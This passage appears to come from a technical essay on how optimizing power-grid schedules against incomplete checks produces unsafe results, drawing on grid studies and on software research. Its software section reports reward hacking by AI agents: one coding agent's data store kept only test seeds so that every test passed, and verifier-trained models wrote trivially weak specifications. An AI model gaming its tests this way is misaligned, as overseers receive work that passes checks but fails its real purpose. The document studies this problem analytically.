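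Suppose the town that draws 200 MW has two lines to the main grid, each with a reactance of 0.4. One is rated at 50 MW and the other at 200 MW. Under the DC model, the lines share the flow equally, so the town can import only 100 MW before the weak line reaches its limit. If the operator opens the weak line, the strong one can carry all 200 MW, and the town saves \$5,000 an hour.

Opening the line also doubles the reactance between the town and the main grid. Under the AC model, the town can then import at most 74 MW while keeping the voltage at 0.95 or above, compared with about 98 MW when both lines are in service. An import of 200 MW has no solution. Opening the line, which saves \$5,000 under the DC model, therefore raises the true cost by about \$1,200 an hour.

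Soroush and Fuller (2014), in *Accuracies of Optimal Transmission Switching Heuristics Based on DCOPF and ACOPF*, tested for this kind of error on 118-bus and 300-bus test grids. They took the lines that an established DC-based method recommended opening and used AC-OPF to estimate the actual change in cost at several demand levels. The method performed "very poorly in several cases" and sometimes increased the cost. Soroush's thesis on the 118-bus system, *Accuracies of Optimal Transmission Switching Heuristics*, reports that the DC-based ranking was especially poor when demand and congestion were very high. A ranking based on the AC model gave very good recommendations but took much longer to compute.

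*Optimal Transmission Switching and Busbar Splitting in Hybrid AC/DC Grids* (2024) notes that lines chosen under the DC model do not bring the same benefits under the AC model. In *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026), Huang, Yang and colleagues ran a conventional solver on the DC version of the problem for a 118-bus grid with 62% more load than usual. The solver opened one line, and the resulting network was not AC feasible. Opening a single line under the AC model could have saved 4.74%.

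This result is stronger evidence than the usual infeasibility of DC dispatches. Baker's theorem concerns a fixed list of generator outputs, which an operator can often adjust to make feasible. Huang and colleagues used an AC solver to choose new outputs and voltages for the switched network, and it still found no feasible solution. However, they count a failure to converge as infeasible, so the result does not prove that no solution exists. The evidence also comes from only one case, because the DC solver opened no lines on their larger grids within its 50-second limit.

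Checking each switching action with AC-OPF removes this error, and Huang and colleagues do this in their own method, which uses a learned model to suggest lines to switch. On a synthetic 2,000-bus grid of Texas with added data centres, opening five lines reduced generation costs by 31.97%. They had raised the data-centre load almost to the point where they could no longer find an AC solution for the intact grid, so savings on a less congested grid may be much smaller.

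Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the AC check still leaves out the N-1 criterion, transient stability and the coordination of protective relays. An open line cannot pick up the load when another line fails, so some of the saving may come from giving up security that the check does not measure. The learned model is not the cause of this omission, since a conventional ranking of lines passed the same check and saved 23.73% by opening a single line.

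### When harder optimization is harmless

A missing constraint does no harm if cheaper schedules also tend to satisfy it. This can happen when the cheap plants are close to the customers, so saving money also reduces the flow on long lines. It also does no harm if a written constraint already rules out the hazardous schedules, as a 74 MW line rating would in the single-line example. If breaking the missing constraint is unrelated to cost, the hazard remains, but searching harder for cheap schedules does not increase it, as the zero-correlation row illustrates.

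Harder optimization is dangerous when the savings come from using up a margin that the verifier doesn't check and no written constraint stops this in time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. Long tails, which make very large discrepancies more likely, favour the harmful form.

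Grids may well have long tails of this kind. A schedule that slightly exceeds a thermal limit may need only a small correction, while one that passes the tip of the voltage curve can black out a region. But an operator would need to know the distribution of these discrepancies to apply the theorem, and rare failures are the hardest part to estimate.

Solving a problem less precisely gives little protection. In the single-line example, the cheapest schedule costs \$10,500 an hour, and a solver that stopped within 1% of this minimum would still import at least 147.9 MW. Reducing the import to 125 MW, where an AC solution first exists, would raise the cost by about 12%, and meeting the voltage limit would raise it by about 36%. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% would therefore make the schedule only slightly worse.

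Giving the optimizer more decisions can greatly increase risk, because each new decision may offer a way to save money that the engineers did not consider when they wrote the constraints. Huang and colleagues therefore allow their method to open at most 1% of a grid's lines. Engineers typically check dynamic stability in advance for the normal network and some close variants, so the limit keeps the search near networks they have studied. It does not guarantee safety, since opening even one important line can make a grid unstable.

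## What changes when the schedule comes from a learned model

A conventional solver can produce an unsafe schedule that passes an incomplete check. A learned model adds risk only if its accepted schedules are unsafe more often than the solver's. That depends on how much schedules can differ and still pass the check, and on what the model learned to copy or minimize.

### Inherited and added risk

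Suppose a proposer handles many similar days, and let $q$ be the probability distribution of its schedules. With $A$ for the accepted set and $S$ for the safe set, the unsafe share of its accepted schedules is

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{q(A \setminus S)}{q(A)} .$$

The proposer affects only $q$. The inherited risk is the value of this fraction when a conventional solver proposes the schedule. The added risk is the change in the fraction when a learned model replaces the solver, and it can be negative.

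A warm start from a learned model adds no risk if the problem has a single cheapest schedule and the solver works through the complete problem to find it, because the warm start then affects only the solving time. The schedule may still be unsafe because the problem omits a voltage limit, but the solver would have returned the same schedule without the model.

When the verifier checks only feasibility, safety depends much more on how the schedule is proposed. In the example of the town that imports power over a single line, a proposer that picks the import at random exceeds the AC maximum one time in six, while the solver exceeds it every time. A learned model that tends to propose moderate imports would therefore be safer than the solver under the same check. A model that has learned to minimize cost would propose an import close to the solver's 150 MW. If engineers use the model's speed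 to generate thousands of candidates and keep the cheapest one that passes, the unsafe share can rise further, as in the earlier selection calculation.

### Two commitments 0.05% apart

Unit commitment falls between these cases, because the solver stops once the schedule's cost is within a tolerance of the minimum. Suppose the schedule for a large market costs \$72 million a day. The market includes the town with two lines and an old gas plant, and running that plant all day adds \$36,000, or 0.05%. The solver has proved that no schedule can cost less than \$71.98 million.

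| Commitment | Cost | Gap to the lower bound | Town after the loss of one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant off | \$72.000 million | 0.03% | Voltage collapses |
| Plant on | \$72.036 million | 0.08% | Voltage stays within limits |

With a tolerance of 0.1%, the solver can stop at either commitment, and the certificate is equally good for both. Without a learned model, which commitment it returns depends on details of the search, such as which branch it explores first. If a learned model supplies the commitment with the plant on as a warm start, the solver may accept it and stop. With a tolerance of 0.05%, the solver would have to keep searching and would switch the plant off.

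The model also makes the choice more consistent from day to day. Suppose the solver alone leaves the plant off on half of the 30 high-demand days in a year. With the line failure rates assumed earlier, the town has a blackout from this cause about once in 60 years. A model that always proposes leaving the plant off would double the frequency to about once in 30 years, and one that always proposes running it would remove this risk.

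Freezing decisions gives the model more influence over the schedule than a warm start does. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that won EPRI's 2025 unit-commitment competition. The method freezes the model's most confident decisions, using separate confidence thresholds for each unit. An optimization program chooses these thresholds to leave as few decisions open as possible while keeping the cost on validation days within 1% of the minimum. On the test days, the method was 20.8 times faster than a full solve, with an average cost gap of 0.48%, and 99.81% of the cases had a feasible schedule.

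This tuning protects against expensive mistakes, but it detects only those that raise the cost or make the schedule infeasible. In the \$72 million market, a 1% tolerance is \$720,000 a day, 20 times what it costs to run the town's plant, so the tuning could accept thresholds that always freeze the plant on or thresholds that always freeze it off. The competition's grid model also had no network, so a local voltage problem could not have appeared in the results.

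### Learning from solver schedules

Suppose engineers train a model for a market that includes this town, and no written constraint requires the plant. The table shows what a model would tend to propose after successful training.

| Training signal | High-demand day, two lines | High-demand day, after a third line is built |
|---|---|---|
| Solver schedules | Plant off, unsafe | Plant off, safe |
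| Operators' past decisions | Plant on, safe | Plant on, safe but unnecessary |
| The verifier's penalties | Plant off, unsafe | Plant off, safe |

A model that copies solver schedules learns to predict the schedules the solver produced on past days. The solver never ran the plant to support voltage, so the training examples don't show that the town needs this, and the model doesn't learn to schedule it.

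On an unfamiliar day, the model can do worse than the solver alone. Suppose a heat wave pushes demand above any level in the training data. The solver alone would switch on almost every plant to have enough capacity, including the one in the town, which would also happen to support the voltage there. A model that relies on the most similar past days would fix that plant as off because it was off on all of them. The solver would then meet demand with a more expensive plant elsewhere, and the schedule would pass even though the town would be at greater risk without the local plant's voltage support.

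Average test results are weak evidence of how a model performs on extreme days. Pramita and O'Sullivan drew their 100 test cases at random from the remaining cases in the Irish benchmark. A random sample can be used to estimate average performance, but it may contain few or no extreme days.

The model also has less influence on the final schedule when the solver has to fill in or repair much of its proposal. Xavier and colleagues found it much harder to predict a warm start than to predict which line limits a problem needs.

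### Learning from operators' decisions

Records of what operators ran can reflect unwritten rules. If operators kept the town's plant on whenever demand was high, a model trained on these records can learn that pattern without voltage data. Its proposed schedules would then be safer than the solver's.

The model learns operators' mistakes and outdated habits in the same way. It also makes errors when operators acted on information that it does not receive. Suppose the records contain 300 days with similar demand. On 30 of them, a line near a second town was out for repairs, so operators kept that town's plant on. If the model's inputs do not include repairs, it cannot distinguish those 30 days from the others. Because the plant ran on only 10% of the 300 days, the model predicts that it should be off. That prediction is right on 90% of the days but wrong on all 30 days when the plant was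 needed.

On days unlike any in the records, the model has no operator decision to copy. Errors can also build up over the day if the model decides one hour at a time. Pramita and O'Sullivan note that imitation models are vulnerable to this once they reach situations the expert never encountered. For example, a model that wrongly switches off a unit with a long minimum down time may face a shortage a few hours later that no operator in the records had to handle.

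The next step can also undo what the model has learned from operators. A solver that receives the commitment with the plant on may switch the plant off to save \$36,000, because no constraint prevents it. Fixing the plant as on would preserve the operators' rule but weaken the guarantee about cost.

### Learning from the verifier's penalties

A model can also train without examples, by minimizing the cost of its schedule $y$ plus a penalty for each violation that the verifier measures:

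$$\text{cost}(y) + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\, g_k(y)\big) .$$

Here $g_k(y)$ is the amount by which the schedule exceeds limit $k$, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. A missing limit has no term in the sum, so the model can violate it without penalty and keep the full saving. If training succeeds, the model produces roughly the schedule a solver would.

Chen and colleagues' network learns from a related signal. For each proposal, an optimization program searches for a nearby, inexpensive operating point that meets all the AC limits. Training then reduces the distance between the proposal and that point. This would teach the network the town's voltage limit with both lines in service, but the town meets that limit even with the plant off. Its voltage collapses only after a line fails, and the AC limits used in training do not cover line failures.

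On days unlike those the model was trained on, the final check can still catch violations of written limits. If a limit was never written down, neither the training nor the check accounts for it.

Training on penalties can also produce schedules that are too cautious. Pramita and O'Sullivan trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out decisions and is rewarded based on the results. The reward was the negative of the sum of operating cost and penalties, which were mainly for unserved demand. The agents switched on about twice as many units as the optimal schedule did, and their schedules cost 39 to 64% more. A simple rule that starts the cheapest units first cost 1.6 to 7% more than the optimum, or 10 to 24% more with unserved demand priced in.

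Pramita and O'Sullivan trace the excess to the way the agents explore during training. An agent's decisions about each unit are partly random, so it sometimes switches off a unit it needs. Losing 200 MW for an hour costs about \$2.5 million at the benchmark's penalty for unserved demand. Even a 1% chance of this has an expected cost of \$25,000, far more than the \$1,500 an hour it costs to run a plant like the one in the town. Running spare units therefore lowers the agent's expected costs during training, because they cover for the units it switches off at random.

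Three further results support this explanation. When Pramita and O'Sullivan added random noise to an economical agent's decisions and continued its training, the agent began to run more units. Simplifying the reward did not remove the excess. The agents also outperformed the simple rule when both faced similar noise.

The extra units might protect a real grid, but only by chance. The benchmark has no network, so the agents did not learn to put units where a town needs voltage support. Better training also removes most of the extra units. Agents that first copied solver schedules and then trained cautiously on the reward came within 2.6% of the optimum. As a learned model's cost approaches the solver's, the model loses these accidental margins and its inherited risk approaches the solver's.

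### Agents in the Learning to Run a Power Network contests

The French operator RTE's contests provide some evidence of what agents learn when a score omits a hazard. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that agents train on a simulator because they can't learn by trial and error on a physical grid. They can change how lines connect, which is cheap, or change generator output, which is expensive. The simulator runs an AC power flow after each action. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organizers ranked the agents with a standard score, but participants could design their own rewards for training.

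*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) compared agents from two of these contests. In one contest, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours each day, favouring heavily loaded lines. The other contest had no opponent but was otherwise similar. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than taking no action, 80 if it keeps the grid running to the end, and up to 100 if it also keeps costs low.

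| Agent | Entered in | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | Contest with attacks | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Contest with attacks | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Contest with attacks | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | Contest without attacks | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| reco_powerline | Simple baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The agent from the contest without attacks lost two thirds of its score when lines began to fail. This fits the idea that an agent does not prepare for hazards left out of its training. But this is only one agent, and it was weaker than the other three even without attacks. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw a firm conclusion from it.

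Their second test is more informative. At every step of 24 simulated weeks, they calculated, for each of the ten lines, whether losing it would overload another. The agent rl_agnet did best on this N-1 measure, but binbinchen and lujixiang did only about as well as the simple baseline, despite their much higher contest scores. Omnes and colleagues suspect that these two agents rely on repairing the grid after a line fails. The contest score rewarded survival, which an agent could achieve that way without keeping the grid secure beforehand.

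That strategy isn't necessarily unsafe, because European rules also let operators count on remedial actions. The N-1 measure evaluates the grid before the agent can respond, so it doesn't show whether a remedial action would work in time. The study also didn't give a conventional optimizer the same score to maximize, so it can't show how much of the risk comes from the learned model and how much from the score.

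Later agents include the N-1 criterion explicitly. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) adds a training stage that favours actions that keep line loading low after a failure. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) simulates line failures after each of its ten most promising actions and chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loading.

That simulation leaves out line 93 because losing it always causes a cascade within three time steps. This is reasonable for ranking actions, since no action would prevent the cascade. But a checker that used the same list of failures would certify the grid as secure against single-line failures when it is not.

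These contest studies all took place in simulation and report no failures of a learned scheduler on a real grid, so they cannot show how often such failures happen in practice.

### A data store that did not store its data

Researchers can measure this gap more clearly in software, because they can test thousands of programs and compare what a checker accepted with what people wanted. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents built key-value stores, which are simple databases that save and return values by key. The agents repeatedly revised each store to make it faster while it continued to pass correctness tests.

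In one run, about 12 revisions made no progress, then the speed jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised human reviewer read the code and found that the store no longer saved the values. The benchmark had generated each value from its key and a small number called a seed. The agent's program kept only the 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a test read it. The output was always correct, so every test passed. The store would have lost real customer data, which can't be regenerated from a seed.

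Krentsel and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, which they define as a false acceptance that arises because optimization benefits from a gap in the requirements or the model. Here the requirements omitted that the store must keep arbitrary values, and the test data were more predictable than real data. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

By contrast, Krentsel and colleagues do not count a hidden timing error as reward hacking just because the tests happen to miss it. An agent is reward hacking if it removes the safeguards against such errors to make a program faster and the tests do not catch the change.

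By this definition, a conventional solver can also reward hack. It switches off the town's plant because that saves \$36,000 and no constraint forbids it. A learned model that leaves the plant off because it was trained only on mild days makes an accidental error, even though the schedule is the same. To tell the two apart, an engineer has to know how the schedule was produced and whether leaving the plant off improved the score.

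The store-building agents also made accidental errors. When the requirements set an 8 GB memory budget, one agent used all of it for an index and left no room for anything else. The program crashed within 30 seconds, so the test caught the mistake.

In another case, the agent exploited a pattern in the test data. The keys were closely spaced whole numbers, so it used each key as a storage position. Liu and colleagues warn that with most other kinds of keys, different entries would share a position and the store would silently return wrong data. A scheduling model that relies on a pattern in past demand could fail the same way when the pattern changes.

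### Weak specifications in Re:Form

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che et al., 2025) measured what happens when the verifier's verdict becomes the training signal. Its models receive a program and write a specification for it, made up of preconditions that state which inputs are allowed and postconditions that state what the program guarantees about its output. A verifier for the programming language Dafny then tries to prove that the program meets the specification, which is easy when the specification guarantees almost nothing.

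The models first learned from examples written by another AI model. Yan and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct syntax and passing the verifier. In a second version, they also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference, meaning that they allow every input the reference allows and guarantee at least as much about the output.

| Model and training | Passes the verifier | At least as strong as the reference | Weaker share of those that pass |
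|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, examples only | 48.0% | 26.6% | 45% |
| … with verifier reward | 85.2% | 30.7% | 64% |
| … with strength reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% | 40% |
| 14 billion parameters, examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% | 46% |
| … with verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% | 60% |
| … with strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% | 36% |

The last column follows from the other two, assuming that every specification as strong as the reference also passed the verifier. It corresponds to the fraction $q(A \setminus S)/q(A)$, with the reference as a proxy for what people want. Training on the verifier's results raised this fraction from 46% to 60% in the larger model, although the verifier did not change.

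One program in the study searches a grid for a princess. The reference specification guarantees that the returned position is on the grid and contains her. After the model was trained with the verifier reward, its specification guaranteed only that each coordinate was at least −1 and less than the size of the grid. Other specifications included statements such as "123 > 122", which are true of any program.

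Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures of the smaller model after training with the strength reward. They classified 60 as weak specifications, 51 as specifications the verifier could not prove, and only 4 as trivial. They conclude that the main problem at this stage was the difficulty of writing strong specifications, not cheating. The share of weaker specifications fell after they added the strength reward, which supports this conclusion because it suggests that reward hacking had caused part of the weakness and that most of the rest was accidental.

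The sample contained only failures, so the 60 cases do not mean that 52% of all the model's specifications were weak. Some of the 60 counted as weak because the comparison with the reference could not be completed, for example when the software could not read the combined file. An AI model wrote the references, so a specification can match its reference and still miss what a person would want.

### Omitted conditions in Verus-SpecGym

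*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications against concrete cases instead of a reference. AI agents read 581 programming-contest problems and wrote a formal specification for each. The test cases included inputs that human competitors had designed to break each other's programs.

A good specification must accept valid cases and reject invalid ones. OpenAI's gpt5.3-codex wrote specifications that accepted every valid case for 76.6% of the problems, but they also rejected every invalid case for only 57.8% of the problems. For Google's gemini-3.1pro, the best model in the study, the share fell from 82.4% to 77.8%. Newer models may do better, but these drops show how many faulty specifications can pass a test suite that contains only valid cases.

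Most of these weaknesses look accidental, since the agents' task was to write faithful specifications and the study did not train them to pass a verifier. But the agents received only valid sample cases, so an agent that revised its specification until the samples passed had no feedback on whether the specification also accepted invalid ones.

The effect of omitting a condition from a specification depends on whether the condition concerns the input or the output. If the specification for a search program omits the assumption that the input list is sorted, the verifier may falsely reject a correct program because it can't prove that the program works. If the program must return the first position of a number but the specification accepts any position, the verifier can approve a wrong program.

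Being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that gpt5.3-codex would specify it completely. Agarwal and colleagues had suitable programming results for 187 of the problems it had specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them. It also reviewed specifications unreliably, approving 49 of 191 wrong ones of its own.

People write weak specifications too. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a random sample from their collection of formal specifications and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy. Some had lost conditions when an AI model translated them between languages, and others were already incomplete when people wrote them.

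### Where the comparison with power grids fails

In *Re:Form* and *Verus-SpecGym*, the AI model writes the requirements, whereas in a grid, engineers write the constraints and a learned model proposes a schedule. Their rates of weak specifications therefore can't be used to estimate how often a learned scheduler is unsafe. Those rates would be more relevant if an operator asked an AI model to write the constraints. The key-value store is a closer match to the grid, because people set the requirements and the agent produced a solution that exploited an omission in them.

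A schedule also offers fewer ways to exploit a checker than a program does. A program can behave differently for each input, recognize patterns in the tests or recalculate the expected answers. A schedule is a fixed list of decisions and outputs, so it can exploit only limits that are missing, wrong or penalized too lightly.

Software researchers can run a program on thousands of difficult inputs with little effort. Grid engineers can simulate many outages, but the simulation may omit the same hazard that the check omits. They also have no complete reference set of constraints, so they cannot calculate the equivalent of the last column in the *Re:Form* table.

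Krentsel and colleagues argue that AI agents make gaps more dangerous partly because human developers use common sense to fill in missing requirements. For example, a human programmer would probably reject a data store that stores nothing. In grid scheduling, however, the usual alternative to a learned model is a conventional solver, which also lacks common sense and already searches for the cheapest schedule the constraints allow. Their argument therefore applies to grids mainly when automation also removes the engineer who would have asked why the town's plant was off.

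## Ways to narrow the gap and what each still misses

Operators can narrow part of the gap by adding more checks to the software. Krentsel and colleagues propose running the checks that need the fewest resources first, from a simple formula through simulators to the real system, so that fewer candidate schedules reach the most demanding checks. If an early check wrongly rejects a safe schedule, no later check can recover it, though later checks can still catch unsafe schedules that earlier ones passed.

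### Safety margins

A safety margin tightens a limit that the solver already has. An engineer enters one number, such as a 10% reduction in every line rating, and the solver needs no new data and little or no extra time. The resulting schedule costs more.

Margins protect against modest errors in quantities the check already measures. In the example of the ten plants with uncertain reserve figures, the plant with the highest listed figure falls short by about 15 MW on average. Holding another 15 MW covers that average shortfall, but not a larger one.

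A margin does little against a hazard that the check does not measure. The town in the earlier example draws 200 MW and imports over a single line rated at 150 MW. A 10% margin cuts the import to 135 MW and costs \$750 an hour, but the AC equations have no solution above 125 MW. Meeting the voltage limit takes a 51% margin, which costs \$3,800 an hour. An engineer would choose such a large margin only after calculating the voltage, and by then a direct voltage check would be more accurate.

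### AC power flow and AC-OPF

Running an AC power flow on the finished DC schedule calculates the voltages, reactive power and losses that the DC model leaves out. It needs extra data, such as the reactive demand of each load, and takes around a second on a large grid. For the town's 150 MW import, it would find no solution, so the operator would know to change the schedule. Such changes often fix the problem, but not always.

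Learned models that predict a complete AC solution need this check too. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) covers 7,140 such predictions for five grids, and none strictly satisfied the AC equations. In every prediction, active or reactive power at the worst bus was off by more than 0.51 per unit (51 MW or Mvar on the customary 100 MVA base). Some predictions came from neural networks with random weights, which would be expected to fail, but others came from two released models.

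Solving the AC-OPF directly avoids the repair, because the solver chooses generator outputs, voltages and reactive power together. Johnson and Shin cite a problem with 78,484 buses that takes about 16 seconds to solve on a graphics processor and about 390 seconds on a conventional one. *ExaModelsPower.jl* (Johnson, Lauinger and colleagues, 2025) reports speed-ups of up to a hundredfold for problems with more than 20,000 variables at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, but mixed results for smaller problems and tighter tolerances. *Scalable Multi-Period AC Optimal Power Flow Utilizing GPUs with High Memory Capacities* (2024) reports that a graphics processor can solve a multi-period problem with more than 10 million variables in under 10 minutes.

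These times do not include the on/off decisions, which still have to come from elsewhere. The solver also finds only a local optimum, so it gives no lower bound on cost.

Even with voltage limits, the solver may use capacitor banks to keep voltages within those limits while the margin to voltage collapse shrinks. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a minimum margin.

### Wider contingency lists and dynamic simulation

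An AC-OPF run with all equipment in service would still switch off the gas plant in the town with two lines, because the voltage there collapses only after a line fails. An AC check that includes line outages reveals the problem. At one second per outage, checking 10,000 outages takes less than two minutes on a hundred processors. Including the outages in the optimization is harder, because each one adds another copy of the AC equations. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method on GPU for Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes a solver for large problems of this kind.

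Engineers can add pairs of outages with a common cause to the list that the verifier checks, though they cannot add all 50 million pairs. If 1,000 pairs share a busbar or tower, adding them makes a list of 10,000 single outages only 10% longer. Engineers can also model every busbar coupler and continue each simulated outage until no further relay would act. These additional checks may make the schedule much more expensive, as in the example where protecting three lines against a busbar fault halved what they could carry. The list still omits combinations nobody thought of, and an AC power-flow calculation describes only steady states.

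Dynamic simulation covers the seconds after a fault, including any chain of relay trips. Engineers must supply data on each plant's inertia, controls and relays, and choose the location and duration of each fault. In a study of a 37-bus grid, solving one AC-OPF and simulating one outage took about 15 seconds on a single processor core. A large grid with thousands of possible faults needs far more computing time, so engineers usually simulate only the faults they consider most dangerous. Errors in the plant models can also make the results inaccurate.

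### How a learned stability constraint works

A simulation tests a schedule only after the solver has chosen it. For stability to influence the choice, the solver needs a formula for it. *Transient Stability-Constrained OPF* (Garcia, LoGiudice and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to obtain one. Engineers can write the differential equations into the optimization, but this is practical only for small grids with simple models. They can derive a limit from simplified physics. Or they can simulate many operating points, label each as stable or unstable, and train a neural network to predict the label.

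The trained network $f$ gives each schedule $y$ a score between 0 and 1, and the solver then handles

$$\min_y\ \text{cost}(y) \quad \text{subject to the AC limits and} \quad f(y) \ge c .$$

Engineers choose the threshold $c$. A higher value restricts the solver to schedules that the network rates as more surely stable.

The solver returns the cheapest schedule that the classifier labels stable. If the classifier mislabels a few unstable schedules that save money, the solver will tend to return one of them, even if the classifier is right about nearly all others. This is a Goodhart effect caused by the classifier's errors rather than by a missing constraint.

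*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that good results on random points do not limit this risk. In its example, $u$ and $v$ each lie between 0 and 1, and the true limit is $u + v \le 1$. The learned constraint ignores $u$ and requires only $v \le 1$, so its error equals $u$. A margin of 0.9 tightens the constraint to $v \le 0.1$ and covers the error at 90% of random points.

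The solver sets $v$ to its maximum, 0.1. If prices also favour a large $u$, it sets $u$ to 1, and the sum of 1.1 breaks the limit. If prices favour a small $u$, the sum is 0.1 and the solution is safe. The share of unsafe solutions therefore depends only on prices and can range from 0 to 100%. A margin of 0.99 would shrink each violation from 0.1 to 0.01 but would not change that share.

Thind and colleagues also measured the effect in problems such as a water network and a chemical reactor. A margin that covered about 90% of random points covered as few as 17% of the solutions the optimizer returned. They did not test a power grid.

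### Tests on power grids

Garcia and colleagues used a model of Hawaii's grid with 37 buses and 44 generators. They called a schedule stable if the frequency stayed above 58.5 Hz after the loss of the largest generator. In each round of training the neural network, they used a solver to find AC-feasible schedules that the network scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain. They then simulated these schedules, added the results to the training data and retrained the network. Thirty rounds produced 15,000 samples and took more than nine hours.

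They then solved the problem for new random loads and simulated each solution. The table covers the 960 loads for which the solver found a solution in every version.

| Inputs to the network | Threshold | Unstable schedules | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stability constraint | – | 12.8% | – |
| Generator outputs and loads | 0.92 | 0.8% | 10% |
| Generator outputs and loads | 0.98 | 0% | 37% |
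| Net power at each bus and total reserve | 0.90 | 2.6% | 7% |

The most accurate inputs lead to different prices for generators at the same bus, which electricity markets do not readily accept. An operator may therefore prefer the less accurate inputs in the last row, which include only the net power at each bus, but 4.6% of schedules remained unstable with them.

For comparison, Garcia and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 ordinary AC-OPF solutions for random loads. This network had over six times as many samples but did not improve stability, and at high thresholds it produced more unstable schedules than using no constraint. Lowering the largest generator's output was the most effective way to stabilize the grid. The network likely failed because its samples contained few cases of this, since that generator is cheap and usually runs at full output.

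The successful constraint covers only one outage. At high thresholds, the solver cut the largest generator's output from 87.2 to 20 MW. Another generator may then have become the largest possible loss, and nobody had trained the network on that loss. The 12.8% is also not an estimate for real grids, because the researchers had removed three generators and changed the limits on how others respond.

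In *Input Convex Neural Network as a Surrogate in Stability-Constrained Optimization*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested learned constraints in unit commitment. They scheduled ten days on each of two test grids and recalculated an index of small-signal stability for every hour. Without a stability constraint, 22.9% of hours were unstable on the 14-bus grid and 26.7% on the 118-bus grid.

The networks are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of the schedule. If low values mean stable, the accepted schedules form a convex region, which a solver can handle with linear constraints. This version removed all the unstable hours, raised costs by 3% and 17%, and added little or no solving time on the larger grid. If high values mean stable, the accepted schedules lie outside a convex region and are much harder to search.

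On the 118-bus grid, the network for this second version was only about 90% accurate. One method of solving it left 2.5% of hours unstable and cost 42% more than scheduling without the constraint. Another found a schedule within an hour for 70% of days, and 5.6% of hours on those days were unstable. The higher cost therefore did not bring more stability. Even the result of zero covers only 240 hours per grid, and training and testing used the same index, so the tests would not have revealed an error in it.

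*Stability-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) also reports that ordinary AC-OPF often gave unstable schedules on grids with 39, 57 and 118 buses. Adding a learned constraint that accounts for uncertainty in its predictions gave consistently stable schedules.

### Defences against the classifier's errors

A trust region is a constraint that keeps the solver close to the training data. Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization*, warn that without one, a model's predictions at the optimizer's solutions cannot be trusted. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) uses the convex hull of the data as the trust region, which is the smallest convex region that contains every sample.

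The hull prevents extrapolation, but it can contain large regions with no samples. If every sample has an import of either 20 or 140 MW, an import of 80 MW lies inside the hull although nobody has simulated it. A trust region can also exclude good schedules. In the Hawaii study, a trust region built around ordinary AC-OPF solutions might have prevented the solver from turning down the largest generator.

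Another defence is a margin calculated from data that the network did not train on. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) offers such a margin with a guaranteed probability of feasibility. Thind and colleagues object that this guarantee depends on an independence assumption about the optimizer's choices, and that the margin comes from random points. They instead draw random prices, let the optimizer solve each case, and use a simulator to count how many solutions fail. They certify a margin only if its failure rate is low enough. In their tests, every certified margin kept the failure rate below its target on new prices. Their guarantee applies only to prices from the same distribution, and only if the simulator is right.

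Engineers can also soften the constraint by letting the solver violate it for a penalty. *Encoding Frequency Constraints in Preventive Unit Commitment Using Deep Learning* (2021) describes this approach for a neural network with relatively low accuracy. It avoids a long search for schedules that satisfy an unreliable classifier, but the solver may accept an unstable schedule if the saving exceeds the penalty.

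The most direct defence is to simulate the solver's own schedule. If the schedule is unstable, engineers add it to the training data, retrain the network and solve again. They also have to simulate the final schedule, because each retrained network can make new errors.

### Proofs about neural networks

A proof about a neural network can cover every input in a given range, whereas a test covers only individual cases. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) used networks that replace the AC-OPF solver by predicting a solution from the loads. They proved limits on how badly these networks could violate constraints for any load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value.

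The proof method, CROWN, encloses each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines. Combining these lines through all the layers gives an upper and a lower bound on the output for the whole range of loads. CROWN is fast enough to run during training, so Giraud and colleagues added the largest possible violations to the quantity that training minimizes. After training, they used a slower version that obtains tighter bounds by splitting the problem into smaller cases.

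One type of neural network predicts only generator settings, and a power-flow program calculates the rest. The proof covers only the settings because it cannot be extended through that program. The other type predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give the power and current. The table shows the proven limits on violations for networks of this second type with three hidden layers.

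| Buses | Neurons per layer | Voltage, ordinary training | Voltage, worst-case training | Generator output, ordinary training | Generator output, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 100 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 100 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 150 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
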